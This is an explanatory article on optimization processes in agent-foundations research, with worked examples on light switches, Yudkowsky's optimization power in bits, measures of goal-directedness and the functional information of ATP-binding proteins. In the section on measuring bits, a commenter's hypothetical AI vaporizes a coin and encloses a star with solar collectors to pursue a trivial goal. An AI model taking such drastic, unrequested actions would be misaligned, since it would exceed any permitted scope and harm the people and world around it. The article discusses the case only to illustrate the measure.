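# Optimization processes: steering the future into a narrow set of outcomes

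## States, baselines, preference orderings and bits

An optimization process is anything that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be improbable without it. The term comes from agent foundations, a branch of theoretical AI safety research that tries to define goals and agents precisely, and it covers very different things. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without foresight. A person planning a journey picks, from the many things she could do this morning, the few that end with her in another city. The Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine invented by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, resets time unless a specified event occurs. Only the traveller has a mind, but all three make a rare kind of outcome happen. The question is what they have in common when they do this, and whether anyone can measure it.

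Yudkowsky described the idea in a series of essays in 2008. In a comment under one of them, *Optimization*, he explained that he writes "optimization process" instead of "optimizer" so that the term covers natural selection and cases such as a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science to produce, as well as a crew of engineers. Researchers still define the concept differently, as the research group Dovetail notes on its own page titled *Optimization*. That page summarizes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space.

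### The mathematical sense of the word

Most people who use the word "optimization" professionally mean something narrower. In mathematics, an optimization problem has an objective function, which is a quantity to make as small or as large as possible, and a set of constraints that determine which points are allowed. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a solution as a point with the smallest objective value among all those that satisfy the constraints. In one of the book's examples, an investor chooses how much to put into each asset, subject to constraints that include the budget and a minimum return. An optimization algorithm is a program that takes such a problem and returns a solution or something close to one.

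Engineers extend the word "optimization" to physical things. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) gives the example of a nail factory whose owners might judge it by how many nails it makes for the cost of its inputs. Flint asks what a program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His answer is based on attractors, a concept from dynamical systems theory.

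In the broad sense, a physical process can optimize whether or not anyone posed a problem. Suppose a wall has ten light switches, and the aim is to turn on as many as possible without having the first two both on. A program can check every combination and report that the best allowed one has nine switches on. It has then optimized in the mathematical sense, without changing the wall. If there were no such rule and a spring behind each switch pushed it on, the wall would end up with all ten switches on, which is only one of 1,024 possible combinations, even though nobody wrote down an objective and nothing returned an answer.

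Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, treats both numerical optimization and a narrower definition common in AI safety as special cases of the broad notion. The AI safety definition requires an optimizer to search internally through possibilities and score them against an objective it explicitly represents. Evolution would not meet that definition because it has no such objective.

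### States and baselines

The same ten switches, now without the rule, can each be on or off. Each switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have 1,024. Each setting is a state, or outcome, and the set of all 1,024 is the state space. A region is any set of states, such as the 512 in which the first switch is on, or the single state in which all ten are on. A state includes only the details in the model. This model leaves out the wall's temperature and colour, so someone who cared about either would need a larger state space.

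Ranking the states by how many switches are on puts the one state with all ten on at the top. Below it are ten states with nine on, 45 with eight, 120 with seven, 210 with six and 252 with five. The counts then fall back to one, for the state with every switch off. Only 56 of the 1,024 states, about one in eighteen, have eight or more switches on.

The figure "one in eighteen" is based on treating every state as equally likely. A baseline is the measure or probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each outcome without the optimization process. Researchers build it in two ways. The simpler way is to count every state equally. For a finite list of outcomes, Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization*, "you can just count", and for a continuous range one adds up volume instead. The other way is to forecast what would happen anyway. Yudkowsky describes the baseline this way in *Measuring Optimization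 Power* (2008), as a prior measure of the "unoptimized probabilities". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly uses a default distribution that represents our beliefs about the outcome if we do not act, or if we take some default action.

The choice of baseline matters. Suppose the switches are worn, so that each one, left alone, ends up on with probability one quarter, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten are on is then one in 1,048,576, compared with one in 1,024 under equal counting. Suppose instead that the last person out usually forgets the lights, and each switch is on with probability nine tenths. Eight or more will then be on 93% of the time with no help from anyone. The springs behind the switches look like a striking optimization process against the first forecast, but they add nothing against a forecast made by someone who knows about them.

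Counting states equally is not a neutral way around this, because the result depends on how the states are listed. If each state records only how many of the wall's switches are on, there are eleven states instead of 1,024, and counting them equally gives "all ten on" a probability of one in eleven.

Altair accepts that the measure depends on the baseline. In his example, a rocket carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. One could spread the baseline evenly over the whole volume of space containing both planets, or only over the orbits the rocket's fuel could reach. The same safe landing is more surprising against the first baseline than the second. In his view, the baseline encodes whatever one wants to measure against. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found this unsatisfying. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimization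 should reflect that, but the commenter argued that specifying the default chances in each place is more or less the whole problem. The objection is strong when nobody has an independent forecast. With the switches, one can at least estimate the baseline by leaving the wall alone for a few hundred evenings and recording the results.

### Preference orderings and utility functions

Ranking the states by the number of switches on gives a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The ordering must let us compare any two states, and it must be transitive, meaning that if one state ranks below a second and the second below a third, the first ranks below the third. It may contain ties. States with the same number of switches on rank equally, as the 45 states with eight on do, so the 1,024 states fall into eleven ranks.

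A state's rank depends only on the state, not on where it is heading. If nine switches on a wall are on and a hand is reaching for the tenth, the state still ranks as nine. Altair makes the same point about the rocket. If the only criterion is whether its samples are safely on Earth, the state ranks no higher with the samples on the launch pad than it would after an explosion.

A preference ordering, as the term is used here, ranks states without implying that anyone prefers them. The term is standard, but Altair avoids it because it suggests that somebody does the preferring. A ball rolling downhill moves up an ordering in which lower positions rank higher, and *Order-theoretic optimization*, an explainer on the mathematics of rankings, notes that there may be "no one" to say what is better or worse. The LessWrong wiki's page on optimization (2026) describes natural selection as having an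 implicit preference for better replicators. Some processes have no such ordering. In evolutionary biology, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and Yudkowsky concludes that a system going through such a cycle is not optimizing while it does so.

An ordering says which of two outcomes is better and is silent on how much better. A utility function attaches a number to each outcome and so fills that gap. The difference shows up as soon as chance enters. Imagine two plans for the wall. The first leaves exactly seven switches on. The second rests on a coin toss, with ten on if it lands heads and four if it lands tails. The ordering ranks ten above seven and seven above four, and cannot choose between the plans. Utilities can, by way of the expected utility, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

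| Utility of a state | Plan 1: seven on | Plan 2: ten or four on | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of switches on | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Square of that number | 49 | 58 | Plan 2 |
| Square root of that number | 2.65 | 2.58 | Plan 1 |

All three utility functions agree on the ranking of every pair of states, and they give three different verdicts on the gamble.

The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Utility functions of this kind come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, leaves those choices unchanged, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather unchanged. The ratio between two differences in utility does have meaning. It shows, for example, whether going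 from seven switches to ten is worth more or less than going from four to seven.

Researchers disagree about whether optimization needs utilities at all. Altair thinks it doesn't, because although an agent needs utilities to choose among actions with uncertain results, natural selection generates mutations, some of which die out, without ever weighing one gamble against another. Mateusz Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, objects that a definition based on ordering alone is quite limiting. One limit is that if one person takes the switches from two on to four and another takes them from eight on to ten, an ordering can show that both improved them but not who did more. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that this comparison typically requires adding a probability measure or a utility function.

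### Bits, entropy and conditioning

Probabilities are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. The base-two logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise two to get that number. For example, 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so its base-two logarithm is 10. The number 56 lies between 2⁵ (32) and 2⁶ (64), so its base-two logarithm is between 5 and 6, at about 5.81.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon made this scale the standard measure of information and named its unit the bit, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay or a light switch, stores one bit, and N of them have 2ᴺ states and store N bits. Shannon found the logarithm practical because adding one relay doubles the number of states but adds exactly 1 to the logarithm, and because two punched cards should hold twice as much as one.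 Adding a second wall of ten switches raises the number of states from 1,024 to 1,048,576, which is hard to picture, but only raises the number of bits from 10 to 20.

Bits also measure how surprising an event is. An event with probability *p* has a surprisal of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. If every setting of the ten switches is equally likely, having all ten on has a surprisal of 10 bits, and having eight or more on has a surprisal of 4.19. Yudkowsky's optimization power is the surprisal of getting an outcome at least as good as the one reached.

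Entropy is the average surprisal over a whole distribution, and so a measure of how uncertain one is before looking at the wall. Shannon's formula multiplies each state's probability by its surprisal and adds up the results:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

Shannon proved that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and that for a given number of states it is largest when all are equally likely. The entropy of a whole system is the sum of its parts' entropies if the parts are independent, and less than that sum if they are linked. In the extreme case, one master lever throws all ten switches together and is equally likely to be up or down. Each switch taken alone still has one bit of entropy, but the whole wall also has one bit rather than ten.

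| Baseline | Chance of eight or more on | Chance of all ten on | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states equally likely | 5.5% | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Each switch on with probability 1/4 | 1 in 2,405 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 8.11 bits |
| Each switch on with probability 9/10 | 93% | 35% | 4.69 bits |
| One lever for all ten | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |

The last tool is conditioning a distribution on a region, which means setting the probability of every state outside the region to zero, then dividing the probabilities inside by their total so that they again sum to one. If we start from equal counting and condition on eight or more switches being on, the probability of 968 states falls to zero, and that of each of the other 56 rises from 1/1,024 to 1/56. Any two states in the region that were equally likely before are still equally likely, because dividing both probabilities by the same number preserves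 their ratio. The chance that the first switch is on rises from 50% to 82%.

Conditioning on that region also lowers the entropy from 10 bits to 5.81. This fall of 4.19 bits equals the region's surprisal, but only because the baseline was uniform. With worn switches, the same region has a surprisal of 11.23 bits, while conditioning on it lowers the entropy by only about 2.4 bits. Conditioning can even raise entropy. Shannon showed that learning one thing never increases uncertainty about another on average, but a particular piece of news can. Someone who gives each light a nine in ten chance of being on starts with 4.69 bits of uncertainty. If she learns that exactly five are on, 252 equally likely states remain, and her uncertainty rises to nearly 8 bits.

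## What it means to steer the future into a narrow region

Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for years before he defined it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI ought to do with its power, he warned readers that he was still using the term "AI", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. "Friendly" was his label for an AI with an objective that is good for humanity. He didn't define the rest of the phrase, but he used the image behind his later definition when he wrote that it takes more influence to direct humanity into a narrow slice of its possible futures than to keep humanity out of one. If a slice contains one in a thousand possible futures, directing humanity into it means ruling out the other 999, whereas keeping humanity out of it usually requires no action.

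In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he came to the general notion of an optimization process while trying to write a science-fiction story. Until then he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the two looked like opposites because people look ahead and natural selection does not. The story involved a physical effect that reached across time. If a certain event had to happen, then whatever led up to it had to happen too, and so on back into the past. The effect involved neither thought nor evolution, yet it also left only a few futures possible. Yudkowsky looked for what the three cases shared and arrived at "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

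He avoided the word "goal" because it makes people imagine a mind that wants something. They then ask, for example, whether the goal is wise, or whether an AI will realize that its programmers meant something else. Such questions suit a person, but they don't make sense for a device that merely makes most futures impossible.

"Process" was also a deliberate choice, because the word can cover more than one person or machine. In a comment on the 2008 essay *Optimization*, a reader pointed out that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but might only get as far as a wooden bicycle on a desert island. The word "process" lets us count the workshop and the internet as well, but then we have to choose where the process ends. Another comment describes two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get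 out. The two processes differ in power if we count the energy as part of the process, and are equal if we don't.

### Optimized, but not optimal

Yudkowsky's standard example of a narrow target is a Toyota Corolla, which has very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Someone who tried one random arrangement of those atoms every Planck interval, which is far shorter than any clock can measure, would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. The target is narrow even among things that drive. If someone shuffled only the air conditioner's parts, nearly all of the thousands of possible results would be cars without working air conditioning.

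The Corolla is optimized without being optimal. Its designers had to hit a tiny region of the possible designs to get a working car at all, but some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster, safer and more economical. Similarly, if the settings of ten switches are ranked by how many are on, a setting with nine on is not the best, but only 11 of the 1,024 possible settings rank at least as high. Yudkowsky does not mean "optimized" as praise, and would apply it equally to the Hillman Minx, an old British family car, and even to a wooden wagon, because sawing boards into random shapes and nailing them together by coin toss would not produce a wagon.

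Popular audiences sometimes told Yudkowsky that this sounded like creationism. Creationists argue that shaking a box of atoms is so unlikely to produce a rabbit that somebody must have made the rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that this is improbable, but he thinks creationists overlook natural selection, which kept some chance mutations and lost others for a few billion years. A very improbable outcome needs some process to explain it, but the improbability alone doesn't show what kind of process it was.

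An observer can recognize a narrow outcome without knowing what it is for. Someone who found alien machinery in space might notice that its cables were flexible superconductors that carried large currents at high temperature. She could recognize them as a remarkably good way to carry electricity from one place to another without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

### Predicting the end without the path

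Anyone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, or the chess program Stockfish can confidently predict that she will lose, but she can't always predict her opponent's next move. If she could, she would play just as well. Yudkowsky treats this combination of a predictable outcome and unpredictable moves as the mark of an optimization process, and the LessWrong wiki page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, uses it as the definition. There he calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", which is useful when supposing that something forced features of the outcome towards a target makes them easy to predict.

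Predicting how most physical processes will end requires following them from the start. To predict where billiard balls will come to rest after a shot, one normally has to work out every collision. The wiki page gives a similar example of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. To predict its path, one finds the steepest direction at each point, allows for momentum, and continues until the ball gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball is heading for the foot of the mountain doesn't help, because it doesn't choose a path that avoids the pits. Assuming that Stockfish is heading for victory does help, because its moves make sense mainly as steps toward a win much later.

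A second difference is the response to interference. Yudkowsky imagines an asteroid on course to hit Earth with great force. With enough warning, a can of black paint could deflect it, and the asteroid would do nothing to return to its original course. A tiger hunting a person adjusts to what she does, following her if she runs or dodges and waiting under the tree if she climbs one. Its ability to adjust is limited, though, and it has no defence against poisoned meat.

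In a comment under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky made this kind of recovery part of the concept. He saw no point in describing a system as having a goal if it reaches its destination through a single chain of causes and any disturbance along the way would make it miss. An optimization process squeezes the future into a particular region "across a range of starting conditions". Alex Flint later built a definition on this property.

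The 2026 wiki page is worded more narrowly in one respect, because its second sentence has an optimization process search for actions and plans "predicted" to hit a target. That fits chess players but not natural selection, which predicts nothing, yet Yudkowsky counts natural selection as a naturally occurring optimizer further down the page. The broader 2008 phrase about squeezing the future fits all the cases he wanted to cover.

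### When to attribute a target

All this assumes that we know the target. The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, commented on *Optimization* that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless we begin with a narrow idea of which preferences are possible. He added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice.

An exchange under *My Naturalistic Awakening* shows how easy such explanations are to construct. As an example of something that maximizes no utility, one reader described a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. Another reader supplied a utility function that the program does maximize: it gives 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to every other history. The first reader correctly replied that if utility can depend on whole histories, everything is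 trivially a maximizer.

Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson borrows from minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that prefers the theory giving the shortest message that encodes both the theory and the data. A target is worth attributing if naming it shortens the description of what happens. It can do so only if it makes some outcomes more surprising than others.

Suppose a small robot moves around a grid of 1,024 cells, and on each of 20 evenings someone records the cell where it stops. Identifying one cell takes 10 bits, so listing all 20 stops takes 200. If all the stops lie in the same block of four cells, one of 256 such blocks that make up the grid, naming the block takes 8 bits and locating each stop within it takes 2 more, for a total of 48. The message must also state the hypothesis, telling the receiver that the robot has a target and how to read the rest. If that takes 30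 bits, the whole message is 78 bits long, 122 fewer than the plain list.

The saving depends on repetition. With a single stop, specifying the block and the place within it takes 10 bits, as many as specifying the cell directly. Each further stop saves 8 bits, so a hypothesis that takes 30 bits to state shortens the message once there are at least five stops. Even if the robot misses the block on two of the 20 evenings, the message is still far shorter than the list. Reporting which two evenings takes about 12 bits, and reporting where the robot stopped instead takes another 20.

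| Where the robot stopped | Bits to name the target | Bits for the 20 stops | Total, without the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no target named | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Always in one block of four cells | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| In the block 18 times, elsewhere twice | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| In 20 scattered cells, with exactly those cells as the target | 139 | 86 | 225 |

The last row quantifies Hanson's objection. One can always claim that the robot was aiming for the cells where it stopped, but naming 20 arbitrary cells takes so many bits that the message ends up longer than the plain list. A code that exploits the fact that no cell came up twice only reduces the total to just under 200 bits, and the bits needed to state the hypothesis must still be added. Similarly, if 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, perhaps a mind wanted exactly that string, but specifying it takes 30 bits,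 the length of the string itself.

Yudkowsky also explained why the problem rarely causes trouble in practice. Most things that people call optimizers keep their preferences for longer than anyone observes them, so a target inferred from the first few observations helps predict later ones. Things of one kind, such as human beings, also tend to have similar preferences. But another reader warned that our ideas of what intelligent beings should prefer come from our own preferences. The warning matters most for aliens and machines. In the robot's case, someone chose to divide the grid into square blocks, and a target with a shape that nobody thought of would look like noise until the robot had made enough stops to justify describing that shape.

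In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky requires not only a short description but also that no better description make talk of optimization unnecessary. For example, if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads would greatly shorten the record of its tosses, but "the coin always comes up heads" shortens it just as much without mentioning a want.

By that standard, the 20 stops alone don't show that the robot has a target, since "it always stops in this block" is as short as "it is aiming for this block". To tell the two apart, we have to interfere with the robot. Suppose someone starts it from a different corner every evening and puts walls in its way, but it still reaches the block, by a new route each time. A record of the routes would now be long, and the rule "it takes a short way to the block" would shorten that record too. As Yudkowsky says in other words, describing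 a system as having a target is useful when we can disturb it so much that we no longer know what steps it will take but still know that it will reach a narrow final outcome. A ball in a smooth bowl fails this test, although it ends at the bottom from every start, because the laws of motion are a short description of both its path and where it ends.

A reader of the same essay found a gap in inferring an optimization process from an improbable outcome. Suppose we know that any such process here would reach outcomes with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰ or less. Then an outcome with a probability of only one in 1,024 is evidence against a process, since a process would be expected to do far better. The right test compares how probable the outcome is with the process and without it. The message-length test does this when applied to both hypotheses, and later researchers turned it into formulas.

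### Agents, devices and a mouse

These formulas build on the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction. In the design stance, which these formulas don't use, we predict that the system will do what it was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Dennett's view as being that we are justified in ascribing goals when doing so is useful for predicting behaviour. Yudkowsky used Dennett's term and offered message length as a criterion for when to take the intentional stance.

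*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) begins with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

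To make this exact, they define a device as a rule that gives a system's next output from its past inputs and outputs. An agent has a utility function instead, and chooses the best action for that function except for occasional mistakes. Each list of hypotheses assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. The observer starts with even odds between agent and device, and Bayes' rule gives

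P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents on the list, and M_d the same for the devices. Both averages are weighted, and in the most general version a description of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. This is how description length enters. A saving of 10 bits multiplies the odds by about a thousand.

Orseau and colleagues ran experiments with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The possible devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules, including one that follows the walls. The researchers report that they classified some paths as the work of agents and others as the work of devices. A triangle that changed its goal partway could still count as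 an agent, as long as the changes were rare.

In their formulas, the probability that the triangle is an agent also depends heavily on the list of possible goals. Suppose the triangle walks 20 steps in a straight line across open floor towards the red balloon, and each step is the only best move. With four equally likely goals and an unknown rate of mistakes, the agent hypothesis gives this path a probability of about 1 in 84. The device hypothesis, which initially assumes nothing about what the triangle does in front of an empty cell, gives it 1 in 1,771. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 95%. If the list had 1,000 possible goals and only the red balloon fitted the path, that probability would fall to about 8% for the same path. Hanson's request for a narrow prior on preferences therefore matters a great deal to the result.

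Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with trying to avoid such choices by listing every computable rule as a possible device and weighting each by its length alone. The list would include programs that work out what an agent with a given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device would be longer than describing it as an agent by at most the length of one such program. They suggest penalizing computing time as well, and mention the option of a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and background knowledge.

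MacDermott and colleagues measure something slightly different, namely how much better than chance one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese either on its left or on its right and moves one way or the other. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model that links the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese.
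2. Choose the variable that might be a decision (the move) and the one that might be its target (getting the cheese).
3. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This covers clumsy mice as well as perfect ones and adds no further assumptions.
4. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and subtract the score of a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

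If the mouse goes for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and the random one −0.69, using natural logarithms. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. In bits, these two goal-directedness scores are 0.28 and 1. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and it is zero if the mouse's moves have no effect on the target. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

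The score in the second step depends heavily on which target the measurer chooses. A mouse that always goes left succeeds half the time and scores zero if the target is getting the cheese, but it gets the full 0.69 if the target is being on the left. The method also compares a goal only with chance, not with the best mechanical explanation, so the ever-heads coin gets a perfect score too if one treats each toss as a decision and heads as the target. Orseau and colleagues are closer to what Yudkowsky asked for on this point, since their devices are the mechanical explanations that a goal has to beat.

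### A fact about the process or about the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and also finds problems with attempts to locate goals in a system's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

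The wording of the LessWrong wiki page has moved in the same direction. Some earlier versions described the system itself, saying that it performs optimization if it moves the world into a specific and unexpected set of states. The version that Yudkowsky last edited in 2026 begins with the observer's viewpoint. He had already written in *Optimization* in 2008 that it is useful to think of a process as optimizing when its goals make it easier to predict. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, he called his test "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". He wrote there that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to take the intentional stance towards a human being, because it could predict us the way we predict the moving parts of a machine.

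That is the best argument for placing optimization in the observer. If the test is whether talk of a target helps with prediction, the result depends on what else the observer can compute. A person with an exact copy of Stockfish, running on the same hardware with the same settings, could compute each move in advance, so "it will win" would not help her predict the game. The observer also decides where the process ends and which targets to consider, and the triangle and mouse examples show that these decisions can change whether the process counts as optimization.

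The counterargument is that the hits and recoveries happen whoever is watching. The owner of the copy can predict every move, but if she changes one of the opponent's moves and reruns the game, Stockfish still wins. Her knowledge means she doesn't need the word "target", but the pattern is still there. The victory also remains just as improbable under the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without Stockfish, which she can calculate as well as anyone. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008: a programmer far cleverer than any human might find writing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as easy as computing a simple series of numbers, but Deep Blue would be no less powerful. He added that a program can look trivial to the person who wrote it and still be squeezing the future: "it's working even if you aren't".

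Both views have drawbacks. Once someone has fixed the boundary, the ordering, the baseline and the disturbances to allow for, whether a process reaches its target is a matter of fact. But by that standard the ball in the bowl counts as an optimization process, and so does the coin if the baseline is a fair toss. We can exclude them by restoring the condition that no simpler description will do, but then a chess player stops being an optimization process as soon as somebody can predict all his moves. The factual reading seems better for a definition, since admitting a few uninteresting cases does less harm than making the classification depend on the observer. An observer would then use the test of description length only to judge when she has good reason to believe in a target she cannot see.

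## Measuring the narrowness of the target in bits

Once we have chosen an ordering and a baseline, we can ask how small a target a process has hit. Yudkowsky proposed a way to calculate this in *Optimization* and returned to it, with more of the complications, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Take the outcome that actually happened, and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including ties.
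3. Add up the baseline probabilities of those outcomes.
4. Take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that sum.

As a formula, the optimization power of reaching an outcome *x* is

OP(*x*) = log₂ (1 / P(outcomes at least as good as *x*))

where P is the baseline. Take the wall of ten switches, ranked by how many are on, with all 1,024 settings equally likely. If the wall ends up with nine on, eleven settings are at least that good. Their share is 11/1,024, or about one in 93, which comes to 6.5 bits. If all ten are on, only one setting is as good, and the result is 10 bits.

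Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits of optimization, and hitting a one-in-a-trillion target takes about 40. Yudkowsky expects most optimization to involve far more than 40 bits. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The formula counts every outcome at least as good as the result because the probability of the exact result doesn't distinguish good results from bad ones here. Every setting of the ten switches has a probability of one in 1,024, so an arbitrary setting with five lights on would score 10 bits, the same as the setting with all ten on. Under the formula, the five-light setting scores 0.68 bits, since 638 settings are at least as good.

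The lowest possible score is zero, which the worst outcome gets under any baseline. A vandal who turns every light off therefore gets zero bits, and we can see that he hit a target only if we reverse the ordering. The highest possible score depends on how probable the top rank was under the baseline. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds a star with solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It gets about one bit, because the coin would have avoided heads about half the time anyway. The formula measures only how well a process hits its target, so the other changes the AI makes don't affect its score.

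Bits add up across independent tasks, as they did for the two walls of switches. Another commenter found this odd in the case of a machine that solves a puzzle with eight states and always leaves it in the best one. The machine scores 3 bits the first time and has a total of 6 after the second, although it has not become any stronger. The commenter suggested calling the running total the "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average score expected on another attempt. An average also allows for luck, since a solver that usually reaches the best state may miss it on the one attempt observed.

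The sum is exact only if we count the results that are at least as good on each wall separately. With nine lights on at each of two walls, that gives 121 joint settings and 13.1 bits, twice the 6.5 bits for one wall. If we care only about the total number of lights on, having ten on at one wall and eight at the other is equally good. This raises the count to 211 settings and lowers the score to 12.3 bits.

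### How far the answer depends on the baseline

Suppose each switch is on with probability nine tenths if nobody does anything. Nine or more will then be on 74% of the time, and a wall with nine on is worth only 0.44 bits. The same wall can score very differently under the other baselines introduced earlier:

| Baseline | Nine on | All ten on | Gain from the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 settings equally likely | 6.54 bits | 10 bits | 3.46 bits |
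| Each switch on with probability 1/4 | 15.05 bits | 20 bits | 4.95 bits |
| Each switch on with probability 9/10 | 0.44 bits | 1.52 bits | 1.08 bits |
| Eleven possible totals, all equally likely | 2.46 bits | 3.46 bits | 1 bit |
| One lever for all ten | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A number of bits means little unless we know the baseline it is measured against. If the third row describes the evenings when the caretaker stays at home, her rounds contribute very little, however rare nine lights may be among all possible settings.

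When two results are ranked by the same ordering, the better one never scores fewer bits, whatever the baseline, because every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one. The baseline can change comparisons between different tasks, however. Getting nine lights on can score more bits than solving a given puzzle under one baseline and fewer under another.

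Large or unbounded spaces make the problem worse. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the search, since a sensible search starts with short programs. But if we count all programs equally, the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program. Another reader proposed giving shorter programs more weight. If a program of L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the additional long programs barely affect the score, and finding a program L bits long can never score more than L bits. This fixes the example, but it also builds a preference for simplicity into the baseline.

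Yudkowsky points out that people also use a baseline without noticing. A solution that comes to mind at once seems probable to us, so an equally good one from somebody else does not seem improbable, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. He thought this partly explained why people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress at all. They were comparing programs with what any person finds obvious, and many programs fell short of that level even though they would have scored well against random output.

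### Proteins that bind ATP

Biologists have a measure of the same form. Jack Szostak proposed it in 2003 under the name "functional information", and he, Robert Hazen and two colleagues developed it in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). Their formula is

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here *x* is a function, such as binding a certain molecule, Eₓ is how well a given sequence performs it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible sequences that perform it at least that well. Since −log₂ F equals log₂(1/F), functional information is optimization power with sequences ranked by performance. The calculation normally counts every sequence equally, though the formula extends to unequal probabilities. A sequence may have many bits for one function and none for another. If no sequence can perform the function, its functional information is undefined.

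The chapter illustrates this with ten-letter messages that report a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would bring the fire brigade, and some misspelled versions might too. Hazen and his colleagues guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would get a quick response to roughly the right place. That makes the target one in 141 billion, or 37 bits (the chapter gives a rounded figure of 36).

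The 1,000 is a guess, but chemists have estimated such a fraction by experiment. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) tested how often a random protein can do something useful, in this case bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around in cells. They made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a stretch of 80 amino acids in random order, and attached every protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it. They then exposed the mixture to ATP fixed to a solid support and collected the proteins that stuck. Because each protein still carried its RNA, they could copy the successful ones and start another round with a mixture richer in proteins that bind ATP.

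Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that 6.2% of the mixture bound to the ATP after eight rounds of selection. The selection produced four new ATP-binding proteins, none of which resembled a known protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ can bind ATP, which is 36.5 bits.

At that rate, the starting mixture would have contained about 60 kinds of binder, most of which the procedure must have lost. If it had contained only the four that survived, the fraction would be one in 1.5 × 10¹² and the score 40.4 bits. A 15-fold error in the fraction thus changes the score by about 4 bits, so even a rough estimate is useful.

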